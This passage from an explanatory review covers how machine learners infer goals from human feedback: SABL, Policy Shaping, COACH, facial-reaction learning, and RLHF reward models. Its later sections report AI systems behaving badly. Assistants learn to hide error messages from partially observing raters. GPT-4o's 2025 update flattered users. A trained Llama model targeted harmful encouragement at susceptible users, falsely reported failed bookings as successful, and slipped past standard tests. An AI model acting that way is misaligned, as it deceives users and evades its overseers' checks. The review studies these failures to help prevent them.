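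The rat task also can't show whether SABL avoids praise loops, because the dog's choice has no effect on where the next rat appears. Loftin and colleagues used simulated teachers for a task in which each move affected where the learner would be next. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle. The teacher might want it to avoid either kind, both or neither, which gave 192 possible tasks. The learner worked out the best route for each task and used the teacher's responses to infer which task the teacher had in mind. For example, praise for a step to the right made every task in which that was the best step more likely.

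The table shows the average number of steps before the learner ranked the true task first, with the number of praises and punishments it had received by then in brackets.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward-focused | SABL, assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 (39) | 47 (41) | 67 (60) | 66 (58) |
| Reward-focused | 69 (54) | 153 (71) | 65 (51) | Usually failed |
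| Punishment-focused | 76 (15) | 191 (37) | Usually failed | 51 (11) |

With a reward-focused teacher, I-SABL needed less than half as many steps as the version that ignored silence, and about as many as the version that knew her habits from the start. A version that assumed the opposite habits did much worse than the one that ignored silence. When the teacher withheld praise, it treated her silence as approval and became more confident in the wrong task. The punishment-focused teacher needed to give very few signals, because she had little to punish once the learner was mostly right.

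These simulated teachers behaved exactly as the model assumes, with fixed habits and an error rate of 0.05 that the learner knew. The results show how much a learner can gain from silence when its model of the teacher is correct. It would probably gain less from the silence of real teachers.

### Policy Shaping

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) also treats feedback as a comment on the action, but its learner plays a game and learns from the score as well as from a teacher, who labels some of its moves "right" or "wrong".

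The obvious way to combine the labels with the score is to convert each label into points and add them, but someone has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. When Griffith and colleagues tuned this method for comparison, the best value was 100 points in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 point in a small version of Frogger.

Their own algorithm, Advise, uses the probability C that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, then:

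P(action is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give a probability of 94%. The learner then multiplies this by the probability it has worked out from the game. Suppose the only moves are left and right, and the learner estimates from the game that left has a 30% chance of being better. If the labels give left 94% and right 6%, the combined probability for left is 87%. Less reliable labels have less effect, because C is closer to 0.5.

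The rule is closely related to SABL's. If SABL ignores silence and C is 1 − ε, each label changes the odds by the same factor in both methods. Advise never treats silence as evidence about the right action. SABL can, but it doesn't learn from a game's score.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in both games, varying how often the teacher responded and how often the labels were correct. Advise did best in six of eight comparisons with three methods that convert feedback into rewards or values. In Pac-Man, however, one of these methods did better when the teacher labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that Advise also turns labels into values, by counting them. Advise does turn them into a number, but it uses that number only to judge the labelled move. It doesn't add up the labels it could receive later, so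 it gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised moves.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried the method with 26 people, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and labelled the moves. Learners that used these labels averaged 462 and 413 points on two boards. Those with a simulated teacher averaged 444 and 372, and those with no teacher averaged 426 and 354. The simulated teacher approved of only one way to win and marked other winning moves as wrong, while people could approve of several good strategies. SABL would have trouble with teachers who approve of several strategies, because it assumes that each situation has only one right action.

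These people gave no label about 30% of the time. Before a second round, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and the average scores fell to 447 and 371. They told the other half that it would take silence as disapproval, and the scores hardly changed, at 459 and 410. How people expect the learner to interpret their silence can therefore affect how useful their feedback is.

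### Mistakes that repeat

SABL and Policy Shaping both assume that a teacher's errors are independent, meaning that one wrong label doesn't make another more likely. Cederborg and colleagues point out that this is an approximation, because someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. Timing errors can repeat too. When a new rat appears every two seconds, a slow teacher may keep praising the dog for the wrong run.

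A teacher who has misunderstood the task may praise the same wrong action three times. If the learner assumes an error rate of 0.05, each praise multiplies the odds that the action is right by 19, and three praises raise the probability from 50% to 99.99%. But if the second and third praises only repeat the first mistake, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 95%. Cederborg and colleagues assumed that labels were right only 70% of the time, which would limit the probability to 93% after three praises. This setting reduces the harm from repeated mistakes, but the learner then needs more feedback from a teacher who is nearly always right.

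## Feedback that depends on what the learner already does

A teacher may praise a beginner for something she would criticise in an expert. Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback, where the policy is what the learner usually does. TAMER and SABL assume that the teacher judges an action by how good it is, regardless of the learner's policy. A program that makes this assumption will mistake a change in the teacher's standards for a change in what she wants.

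Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as the learner improves. Policy-dependent feedback would explain this, but so would tiredness.

### The same step after three different histories

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an online experiment to separate the two explanations. Paid workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing, similar to the scale in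 Ho and colleagues' experiments.

Each participant trained the dog for three rounds, and the dog ignored the feedback. In the first two rounds, the dog performed badly for one group, passably for another and well for the third. In the last round it performed passably for everyone, so all three groups judged the same first step, from the same starting place and after the same number of rounds.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
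|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

MacGlashan and colleagues first tested whether each group's ratings differed from 0. The positive ratings after bad behaviour and the negative ratings after good behaviour were just significant at the 5% level, and the negative ratings after passable behaviour were significant at the 1% level. When the researchers compared the groups, the ratings after bad behaviour differed from both of the others at the 1% level, but the other two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

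Tiredness can't explain these results, because all the participants had done the same amount of work. A program that treats feedback as a comment on the action alone would learn from the first group that the step is right and from the other two that it is wrong.

However, the experiment covers only one step of one task, and MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part. People in the same group also disagreed, and some apparently punished a detour even when it was an improvement. After bad behaviour, at least half of them gave the step 24 or more, so the lower half must have averaged below 0 for the mean to be 9.8.

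### Comparing an action with the learner's average

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning that measures how much better an action is than what the learner does on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) = [sum over all actions b of P(b | s) × Q(s, b)]

P(b | s) is the probability that the learner chooses action b in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as the learner usually does. In noisy-rational choice, Q(s, a) is instead the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible.

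Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. A beginner that crosses the green squares 90% of the time and takes each of the other routes 5% of the time averages 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8, so the detour has an advantage of 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. The table also includes a dog that takes the detour 80% of the time and each other route 10%, which averages 5.8, and one that takes the shortest route 90% of the time and each other route 5%, which averages 9.3.

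| Action | Usually crosses green | Usually takes the detour | Usually takes the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the green squares | −0.8 | −5.8 | −9.3 |
| Take the detour | +5.2 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| Take the shortest route | +9.2 | +4.2 | +0.7 |

A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage will praise the detour at first, say almost nothing once it becomes a habit, and criticise it when the dog can do better.

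Her praise for the shortest route also fades, from 9.2 to 0.7, although the route is as good as ever. If the learner takes an action with probability p, that action contributes the share p of the learner's average. Subtracting this average gives:

advantage = (1 − p) × (value of the action − average value of what the learner does otherwise)

As p approaches 1, the advantage approaches 0, so a teacher can stop commenting on a behaviour once the learner has adopted it, and doesn't have to announce that training is over. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to reduce praise in this way, and to reward an imperfect action only until the animal can improve on it.

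The dog experiment fits this theory only partly. A dog that has always taken the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the advantage is 0. Yet the people who rated this dog gave the lowest ratings of all. Perhaps they expected it to have learned something from two rounds of feedback. If so, they compared its behaviour with what they expected, as in Jeon and colleagues' model of praise, rather than with what it usually did.

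### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for this kind of feedback, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each result was than expected. COACH keeps the actor but replaces the critic with the teacher's feedback.

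The actor has adjustable numbers, θ, that determine the probability of each action. After feedback f on action a, COACH changes them by:

Δθ = α × f × ∇P(a | s) / P(a | s)

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and ∇P(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that most steeply increases the probability of action a. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged.

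Suppose the beginner dog has one number for each route and turns these numbers into probabilities with softmax. It takes the detour and receives feedback of 5.2. With α = 0.05, the number for the detour rises by 0.05 × 5.2 × 0.95, or about 0.25, and the number for crossing the green squares falls by about 0.23. The probability of taking the detour rises from 5% to about 8%.

Dividing by P(a | s) prevents common actions from counting for more just because the teacher sees them more often. On average, the division cancels the probability of choosing the action, and the change in one state is:

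average Δθ = α × [sum over all actions a of A(s, a) × ∇P(a | s)]

An established theorem about reinforcement learning shows that this, summed over the states the learner visits, is the direction in which its total expected reward rises fastest. If its steps are small enough, the learner therefore keeps improving until no small change to its policy would help. This is a local optimum, so a very different policy could still be better.

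The proof allows for some departures from the exact advantage. Random errors cancel out over time. The teacher can also add or subtract the same amount for every action in a state, because the actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others by the same total. A teacher who is equally generous about every action therefore does no harm on average. The people who punished the steadily passable dog might do no harm either, provided they would have marked down its other actions equally. But the proof doesn't cover a teacher who favours one action for no good reason, and a teacher with only a few buttons can only roughly approximate the advantage.

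Another difficulty is that people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took 6 to 24 more actions before the feedback arrived. COACH applies the feedback at full weight to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and the weight shrinks by 5% for each step further back. An action from 0.8 seconds earlier still gets about 40% of the full weight.

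A second setting lets the teacher reward a long series of actions, because each action's weight shrinks by only 0.01% per step. An action from a minute earlier keeps more than 80% of its weight.

### Three algorithms and three kinds of teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward. The learner had to cross a grid of 40 squares while avoiding a row of six forbidden ones. One simulated teacher gave feedback only when the learner reached the goal or entered a forbidden square. A second also praised every correct step. A third gave feedback equal to the advantage. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and teacher 99 times.

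| Simulated teacher's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for results only | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly when feedback affected only the latest action |
| Praise for every correct step | Did poorly because of praise loops | Best by a small margin | Learned well |
| Advantage | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 rounds | 29% of runs never improved in 100 rounds | Best |

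When MacGlashan and colleagues let feedback affect earlier actions too, COACH learned reasonable behaviour from points for results, though more slowly than Q-learning. Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so the comparison doesn't show which would learn best from people. Also, the simulated teacher calculated the advantage exactly from the learner's policy, which no person could do.

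### Teaching a robot

The researchers then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The teacher gave feedback by pressing buttons worth +1, +4 or −1 on a game controller. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried to teach it, each in under two minutes. Three were simple responses to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away from it.

The other two behaviours combined several lessons. In one, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, then learned to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, it went back and forth between them. In the other, the teacher used the ball as a lure to lead the robot to the cylinder, then pressed +4 to reward the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the lure.

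TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the other two. It tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones, so the teacher had to repeat them.

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

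Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying still, because of the many rapid rewards, and 3 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 for staying still is less than TAMER predicted, so it lowers its estimate for that action. If the new estimate is below 3, TAMER moves forward, even though the teacher praised staying still. A teacher whose praise fades as the learner improves will cause this problem unintentionally. COACH avoids it because any praise makes the praised action more likely.

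These trials show that COACH can work on a real robot that makes decisions in quick succession. They are weak evidence that it suits ordinary teachers, because one of the paper's authors did the teaching and deliberately used fading praise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that this version learned from images in Minecraft.

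### What the teacher has to guess

A teacher would have to know the learner's policy to give feedback equal to the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that she can only estimate the policy by watching the learner. If she misjudges how well the learner usually does in a state, the error is the same for every action there and cancels out on average.

A wrong guess about what the learner will do next can cause more trouble. Suppose one step takes the dog to a corner where the shortest route begins, but from there the dog still crosses the green squares nine times in ten. With the values above, stepping to the corner is worth 1 and the detour is worth 6. A teacher who assumes that the dog will take the shortest route from the corner will value that step at 10 and praise it more than the detour. COACH will then make the dog go to the corner more often, so the dog will cross the green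 squares more often until the teacher corrects that as well.

MacGlashan and colleagues did not compare what people think the learner's policy is with its actual policy, leaving that to future work. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have still paid little attention to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

### Evidence from more people

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed feedback from 50 people, collected for an earlier study, *GUIDE* (2024). Each person continuously rated a learner playing three visual games, with five minutes of bowling and ten minutes each of a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to find similar moments of play and saw that the same person often rated them very differently, though this was less clear in bowling. They conclude that people's expectations rise during training, so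 a teacher may reward exploration early on and penalise it later.

This is a larger and more realistic sample than one step by a scripted dog, but it is weaker evidence of policy dependence because Ji and Chen did not hold the behaviour constant while changing only the learner's history. Tiredness or inattention could also make someone rate similar moments differently.

Their remedy is to compare ratings only within five-second windows, where the person's standard should be nearly constant. If someone rates one moment 0.6 and another 0.2 within the same window, the program records that she preferred the first. It treats differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. When the feedback was of high quality, learners trained on these comparisons did better than those trained to predict the raw ratings. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since ten ratings in a window yield 45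 comparisons.

GUIDE adds people's ratings directly to the reward from the game. Ji and Chen say it performs better in difficult visual tasks, even though it ignores changes in people's standards. A more accurate model of feedback therefore doesn't guarantee a better learner.

Researchers now often assume that a teacher's standards shift as the learner's behaviour changes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lets people grade poor behaviour more finely early in training, when most behaviour is poor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still relies on MacGlashan and colleagues for the claim that feedback depends on the learner's current policy.

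### Learning from faces

People also react to a learner without meaning to teach it. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, but lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. The researchers said only that they were recording the participants' reactions for research.

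A reaction could track at least three things:

- Reward: what the taxi has just earned or lost.
- Optimality: whether its last move was the best one available.
- Advantage: whether the move was better than its usual behaviour.

A taxi earns nothing for a step towards a distant passenger, but that step may be the best move and better than what the taxi usually does. If the taxi always picks up the nearest passenger, doing so again earns $6 but has an advantage of 0, because it is no better than what the taxi usually does.

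Cui and colleagues trained a neural network on facial expressions and head movements to predict which of the three paid events had occurred. They then used its predictions to rank the events from best to worst. On set-aside recordings of the same 17 people, the rankings were significantly better than chance. Six of the researchers tried a similar task, watching the faces beside a version of the game with disguised objects. Five did better than chance on average, but only one significantly so.

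People smiled often, but after good and bad events alike, so smiles carried little information. Nods and frowns were more informative. They typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event, later than button presses did.

In an informal test, the taxi used live reactions from ten of the researchers' friends to work out which events were good. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. The network also helped rank a robot arm's attempts to sort recycling, a task it had not trained on. For that test, the researchers averaged the network's scores across people who had also watched the taxi.

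These results show that faces carry information about reward, but not that they track reward better than they track optimality or advantage. When Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict optimality and advantage, the networks memorised the training data and did no better on new data than guessing the average. The researchers suspect this happened because optimality and advantage can change from one move to the next, while the recordings of two successive moments look almost the same. Rewarded events are further apart and easier to match with a reaction.

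The taxi also switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. It never improved, so the study could not test whether people react differently to the same move as a learner gets better.

In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) followed people's reactions for longer. In one study, 72 people played six rounds of the video game Space Invaders with a robot partner. In the third and fourth rounds, the robot crossed to the player's side of the screen three times to help. In the last two rounds, it crossed once, after clearing its own side. Players' faces were more active during the earlier visits. In the other study, a robot photographer told jokes and changed its pose. The facial activity of the 40 participants declined slightly over 24 such actions.

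Candon and colleagues argue that a program must consider the history of an interaction when it interprets a person's face. Their measure adds up all facial movement, so it can't show whether people became harder to please or just got used to the robot.

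## Ratings and comparisons used to train chat assistants

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's choices between answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A program infers from many such choices what people want from an answer, and the developer trains the assistant to provide it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

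OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. OpenAI first trains a general language model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. In standard RLHF, the rating comes from a reward model, a neural network fitted to people's comparisons of responses.

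This is also goal inference, with the raters' choices as evidence of a hidden reward function. But the program usually looks for the one reward function that best fits everyone's choices, rather than keeping a posterior over what each user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues, who propose assistance games as an alternative, argue that an assistant trained to produce single replies that get high ratings has little reason to ask what an unclear request means.

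### Fitting a reward model

The usual model of the rater is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then:

P(rater picks A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Comparing two responses is a noisy-rational choice with only two options, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents it. Developers can set β (how reliably the person picks the higher-reward response) to 1, because they cannot separate it from the scale of the rewards using choices alone.

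Suppose a user asks how to sort rows without moving the header. Answer A is short and correct, while answer B is longer and leaves out a step. The untrained reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5, so it predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.38. The rater picks A.

Training reduces the loss, −ln P(observed choice), which is 0.97 here. To reduce it fastest, a training step raises A's score and lowers B's by the step size times 1 − 0.38, or 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, A's score rises to 1.31 and B's falls to 1.19, so the predicted probability of A becomes 0.53. If the model had already given A a probability of 0.95, the same choice would have moved each score by only 0.025.

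The program adjusts the network's internal numbers, not the two scores directly, so the scores of similar answers change too. This lets the reward model score answers that nobody has compared, but it also spreads any mistake to those scores.

If 73% of raters pick A, the best-fitting difference in reward is 1. Lang and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues that infinitely many such comparisons reveal every difference in reward, if raters follow the formula and see everything that matters. The proof depends on raters being inconsistent. If every rater always picks A, no finite difference fits best, and the choices are the same whether A is slightly or vastly better.

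### Raters who disagree

The formula predicts that raters will sometimes disagree even when they share the same reward function. If each rater picks A with probability 0.73, two raters will agree only 61% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, they will agree 82% of the time. Low agreement alone therefore does not show that the formula is wrong.

A model that fits one reward to all raters is wrong when they want different things. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters always prefer a brief answer and 40 always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting difference in reward is 0.41 in favour of the brief answer, the same as if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each chose the brief answer 60% of the time. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the two cases, because raters with firm preferences would always repeat their choice, while nearly indifferent ones would do so only 52% of the time. An assistant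 trained on the fitted scores would give everyone brief answers, including the 40 who wanted detail.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that raters differ in this way. Buyl and colleagues (2025) found that raters have a lot of freedom in interpreting instructions such as "choose the more helpful answer", and that their judgements often vary. Treiman and colleagues found that people change their judgements when they believe a program will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. The person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example similarly chooses an action for what it will teach the robot.

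One remedy is to assume several types of rater, each with its own reward function. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, on raters whose types are hidden. Suppose 60% of raters are of a type that picks brief answers with probability 0.9, and the rest pick them with probability 0.2. If a rater picks a brief answer once, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 60% to 87%. The assistant must still infer which type its user is.

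Raters also differ in skill, which a developer can represent by giving each rater a separate β. Suppose A is equally likely to be better than B by 1 or worse by 1. A careful rater with β = 3 picks A, and two careless raters with β = 0.5 pick B. The careful rater's choice multiplies the odds that A is better by about 20, and each careless rater's choice divides them by about 1.6. The posterior probability that A is better is therefore 88%, even though a majority vote would favour B.

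Estimating each rater's β is harder than using it. If the program treats agreement with other raters as a sign of skill, it will give a low β to someone who reads carefully but has unusual tastes. The 40 raters who wanted detail could lose influence this way.

Neither remedy helps if nearly all raters share the same bias. Suppose the true reward of the correct short answer A is 1 higher than that of B, but raters are impressed by length, which adds 1.5 to B's apparent reward. They will then pick A only 38% of the time. The fitted reward model will score B higher by 0.5, and adding raters will only make that estimate more precise. Comparing answers of equal length would remove this bias, but the developer has to suspect it first.

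People may also favour responses that agree with them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, a behaviour called sycophancy. That work gives some evidence that RLHF contributes to sycophancy, but Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much comes from RLHF and how much was already present after the model's initial training on text.

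### What a comparison expresses

Researchers also disagree about what people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour. The standard model says that they add up the reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret:

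regret = [sum over steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(picks 1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret of 2 − regret of 1]))

V\*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. Each term is the negative of the advantage, computed for the best policy instead of the learner's own.

Suppose a van loses 1 point for each move and gains 50 when it reaches its destination, ten moves away. On path 1 it makes two moves towards the destination, for a total reward of −2. On path 2 it makes two moves away and picks up two coins worth 1 point each, for a total of 0. After path 1 the van can still finish with 40 points, the highest total possible from the start, so the regret is 0. After path 2 it is twelve moves away and can finish with at most 38, so the regret is 2. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer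 path 1 with probability 0.12, and the regret model predicts 0.88.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game of this kind on a grid of 100 squares. They recruited people online, taught them the dollar value of every object and let them practise, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

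| Model of the rater | Average loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 means that the regret model typically gave the person's choice a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Both figures look low partly because people could answer "same". Each such answer counts as half a vote for each path and adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, however good the model. The game also suited the regret model poorly, because the model assumes that people can recognise good decisions and Knox and colleagues had designed the game to make the best route hard to see.

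When a program learned a reward function from about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always did. If anything, the data gave the summed-reward model an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the preferences solely to help it. Without those preferences, the reward function learned with that model had led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

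They also prove that choices based on summed reward can leave out information that a program needs. Suppose a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A rater who compares outcomes and never errs will put winning above the safe option and losing below it, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so her choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. The choices of a rater who judges by regret do show this, because she prefers the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, even if the gamble lost.

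Most chat training compares single replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that this largely removes the difference between the two models. The fitted score is the same under both, but it can mean different things. For example, a rater who judges only the reply itself might mark down a clarifying question because it gives the user nothing immediately, while a rater who considers how it helps the rest of the conversation might think it the best reply available. The dispute should matter more as developers train assistants on long conversations and tasks with many steps.

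*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program treats their judgements as based on summed reward. If the program learns perfectly how far each action falls short of the best one, the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The program can then choose correctly by taking the highest-scoring action at each step, without planning. But if small errors leave a loop of actions with scores above 0, a program that maximises its total score will repeat the loop forever.

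### Changing the rater instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the model the program assumes. They used the delivery game again and compared groups of people who had learned the same rewards. Some groups saw the summed reward or the regret of each path on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these before they started. For a third set of groups, the researchers changed only the question. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which one reflected "better decision-making".

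| What changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values on the screen | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

Developers can't display the values in real training, because they would have to know the reward function already. Training raters is practical, but it didn't always help. People trained to add up rewards followed that model more closely, but in the original game their choices produced worse reward functions than untrained people's choices did. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what can be learned from summed reward.

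They suspect that calculating regret tired people before they reached the second game. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained in summed reward. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained people's judgements in that game better than the summed-reward model fitted trained people's, which supports Knox and colleagues' view of how people naturally judge.

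In a version with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither new question produced a significant shift towards its intended model. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where a path had led, luck included, but it moved them significantly towards the regret model. Most of the groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices even though choices by the same person are not independent. The results are therefore probably less certain than the significance levels indicate.

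The researchers aimed to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. In the game, they could distinguish the two because they had assigned the rewards themselves. A rater of chat answers has her own preferences, so a developer cannot easily tell whether a new question has helped her express them more clearly or led her to judge something else.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

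An assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of sight. Lang and colleagues studied what such an assistant learns when raters see only part of this work. In their example, a rater reads a log of an assistant installing software, and the assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the rater and not attempting it is worth 0. When a log shows no error message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so she values that log at −0.5. She values a log that shows the error at −5. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but an assistant trained on them learns to hide its errors.

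Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best, it leads her to overestimate the results more than the best policy would, gives up real value to keep her from underestimating them, or both. An assistant does the second when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it worked. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

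Modelling what the rater believes about the hidden part can help. In four small simulated cases, this method found the best policy three times, while the ordinary method never did. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Modelling these beliefs requires knowing how likely the rater thinks each hidden event is. Even then, if two outcomes always look identical to her, no number of comparisons will reveal which one she prefers.

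### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can give feedback as well as paid raters, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

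Giving the thumbs signal more weight can change which reply wins, even if the replies' scores on each signal stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering reply scores 1 and 1.5. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, the honest reply wins by 2 to 1.75. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 2.5 to 2.

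OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company published no test that removed one change at a time. The thumbs signal probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. It ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in a trial that measures their approval, so the trial could not be an independent check on the new signal.

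Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may press thumbs-up on an encouraging reply and later regret the decision it encouraged, but the rating records only the user's initial opinion. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when the measurements look good.

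### When the assistant can tell users apart

Williams and colleagues studied a more extreme version of this problem. In repeated rounds, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on positive and negative feedback from other language models playing users. Some of these simulated users approved of harmful replies, such as encouragement to take drugs, and the assistant learned to give such replies within a few rounds. In another setting, it learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

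The effect persisted even when only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful replies, because the assistant could see descriptions of the users' characters. It learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice, which earned more approval than treating everyone alike. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained assistant and the original model.

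Adding safety examples to the training did little. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of making them.

The users were simulated and gave feedback as the researchers instructed, so the study shows what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who chat with the assistant themselves are an exception, since their messages may reveal something about them.

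### Why developers still use comparisons

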